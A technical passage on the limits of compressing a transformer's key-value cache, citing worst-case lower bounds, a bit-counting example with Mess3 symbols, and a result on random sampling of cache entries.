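A transformer that generates text stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with the text, and compressing it to a fixed size would turn the transformer into a predictor with fixed memory.

Haris and Onak proved in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) that the key-value cache cannot be substantially compressed in the worst case. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) reports that the cache needs space of order n × w for n tokens and vectors of width w. It also proves a bound of the same order for one form of tensor attention, a variant that combines more than two tables of vectors.

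The worst case allows arbitrary keys and values, but a real network computes them from tokens. In the four-layer transformer of Riechers and colleagues, the cache for eight Mess3 symbols takes 131,072 bits, but the symbols carry at most 12.7 bits because each has three possible values. At full length, the cache can be in at most 3⁸ = 6,561 states, and the lower bound should use this number as K. Storing the symbols and recomputing the vectors would save almost all the space but require more computation for each new symbol.

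Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, study how a cache's redundancy affects whether it can be compressed accurately. They prove that once attention can pick out individual tokens sharply, no method can beat keeping a random sample of the cache in all cases unless it uses information about what later tokens will look up. This limit holds however redundant the cache is.

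When the teacher repeats 1,000 random bits, each bit matters exactly once, and a method with no information about when each bit will be needed cannot identify which cache entries are safe to drop. With the two-regime source, the most recent symbols are always the useful ones, so a cache that keeps only those loses almost nothing.
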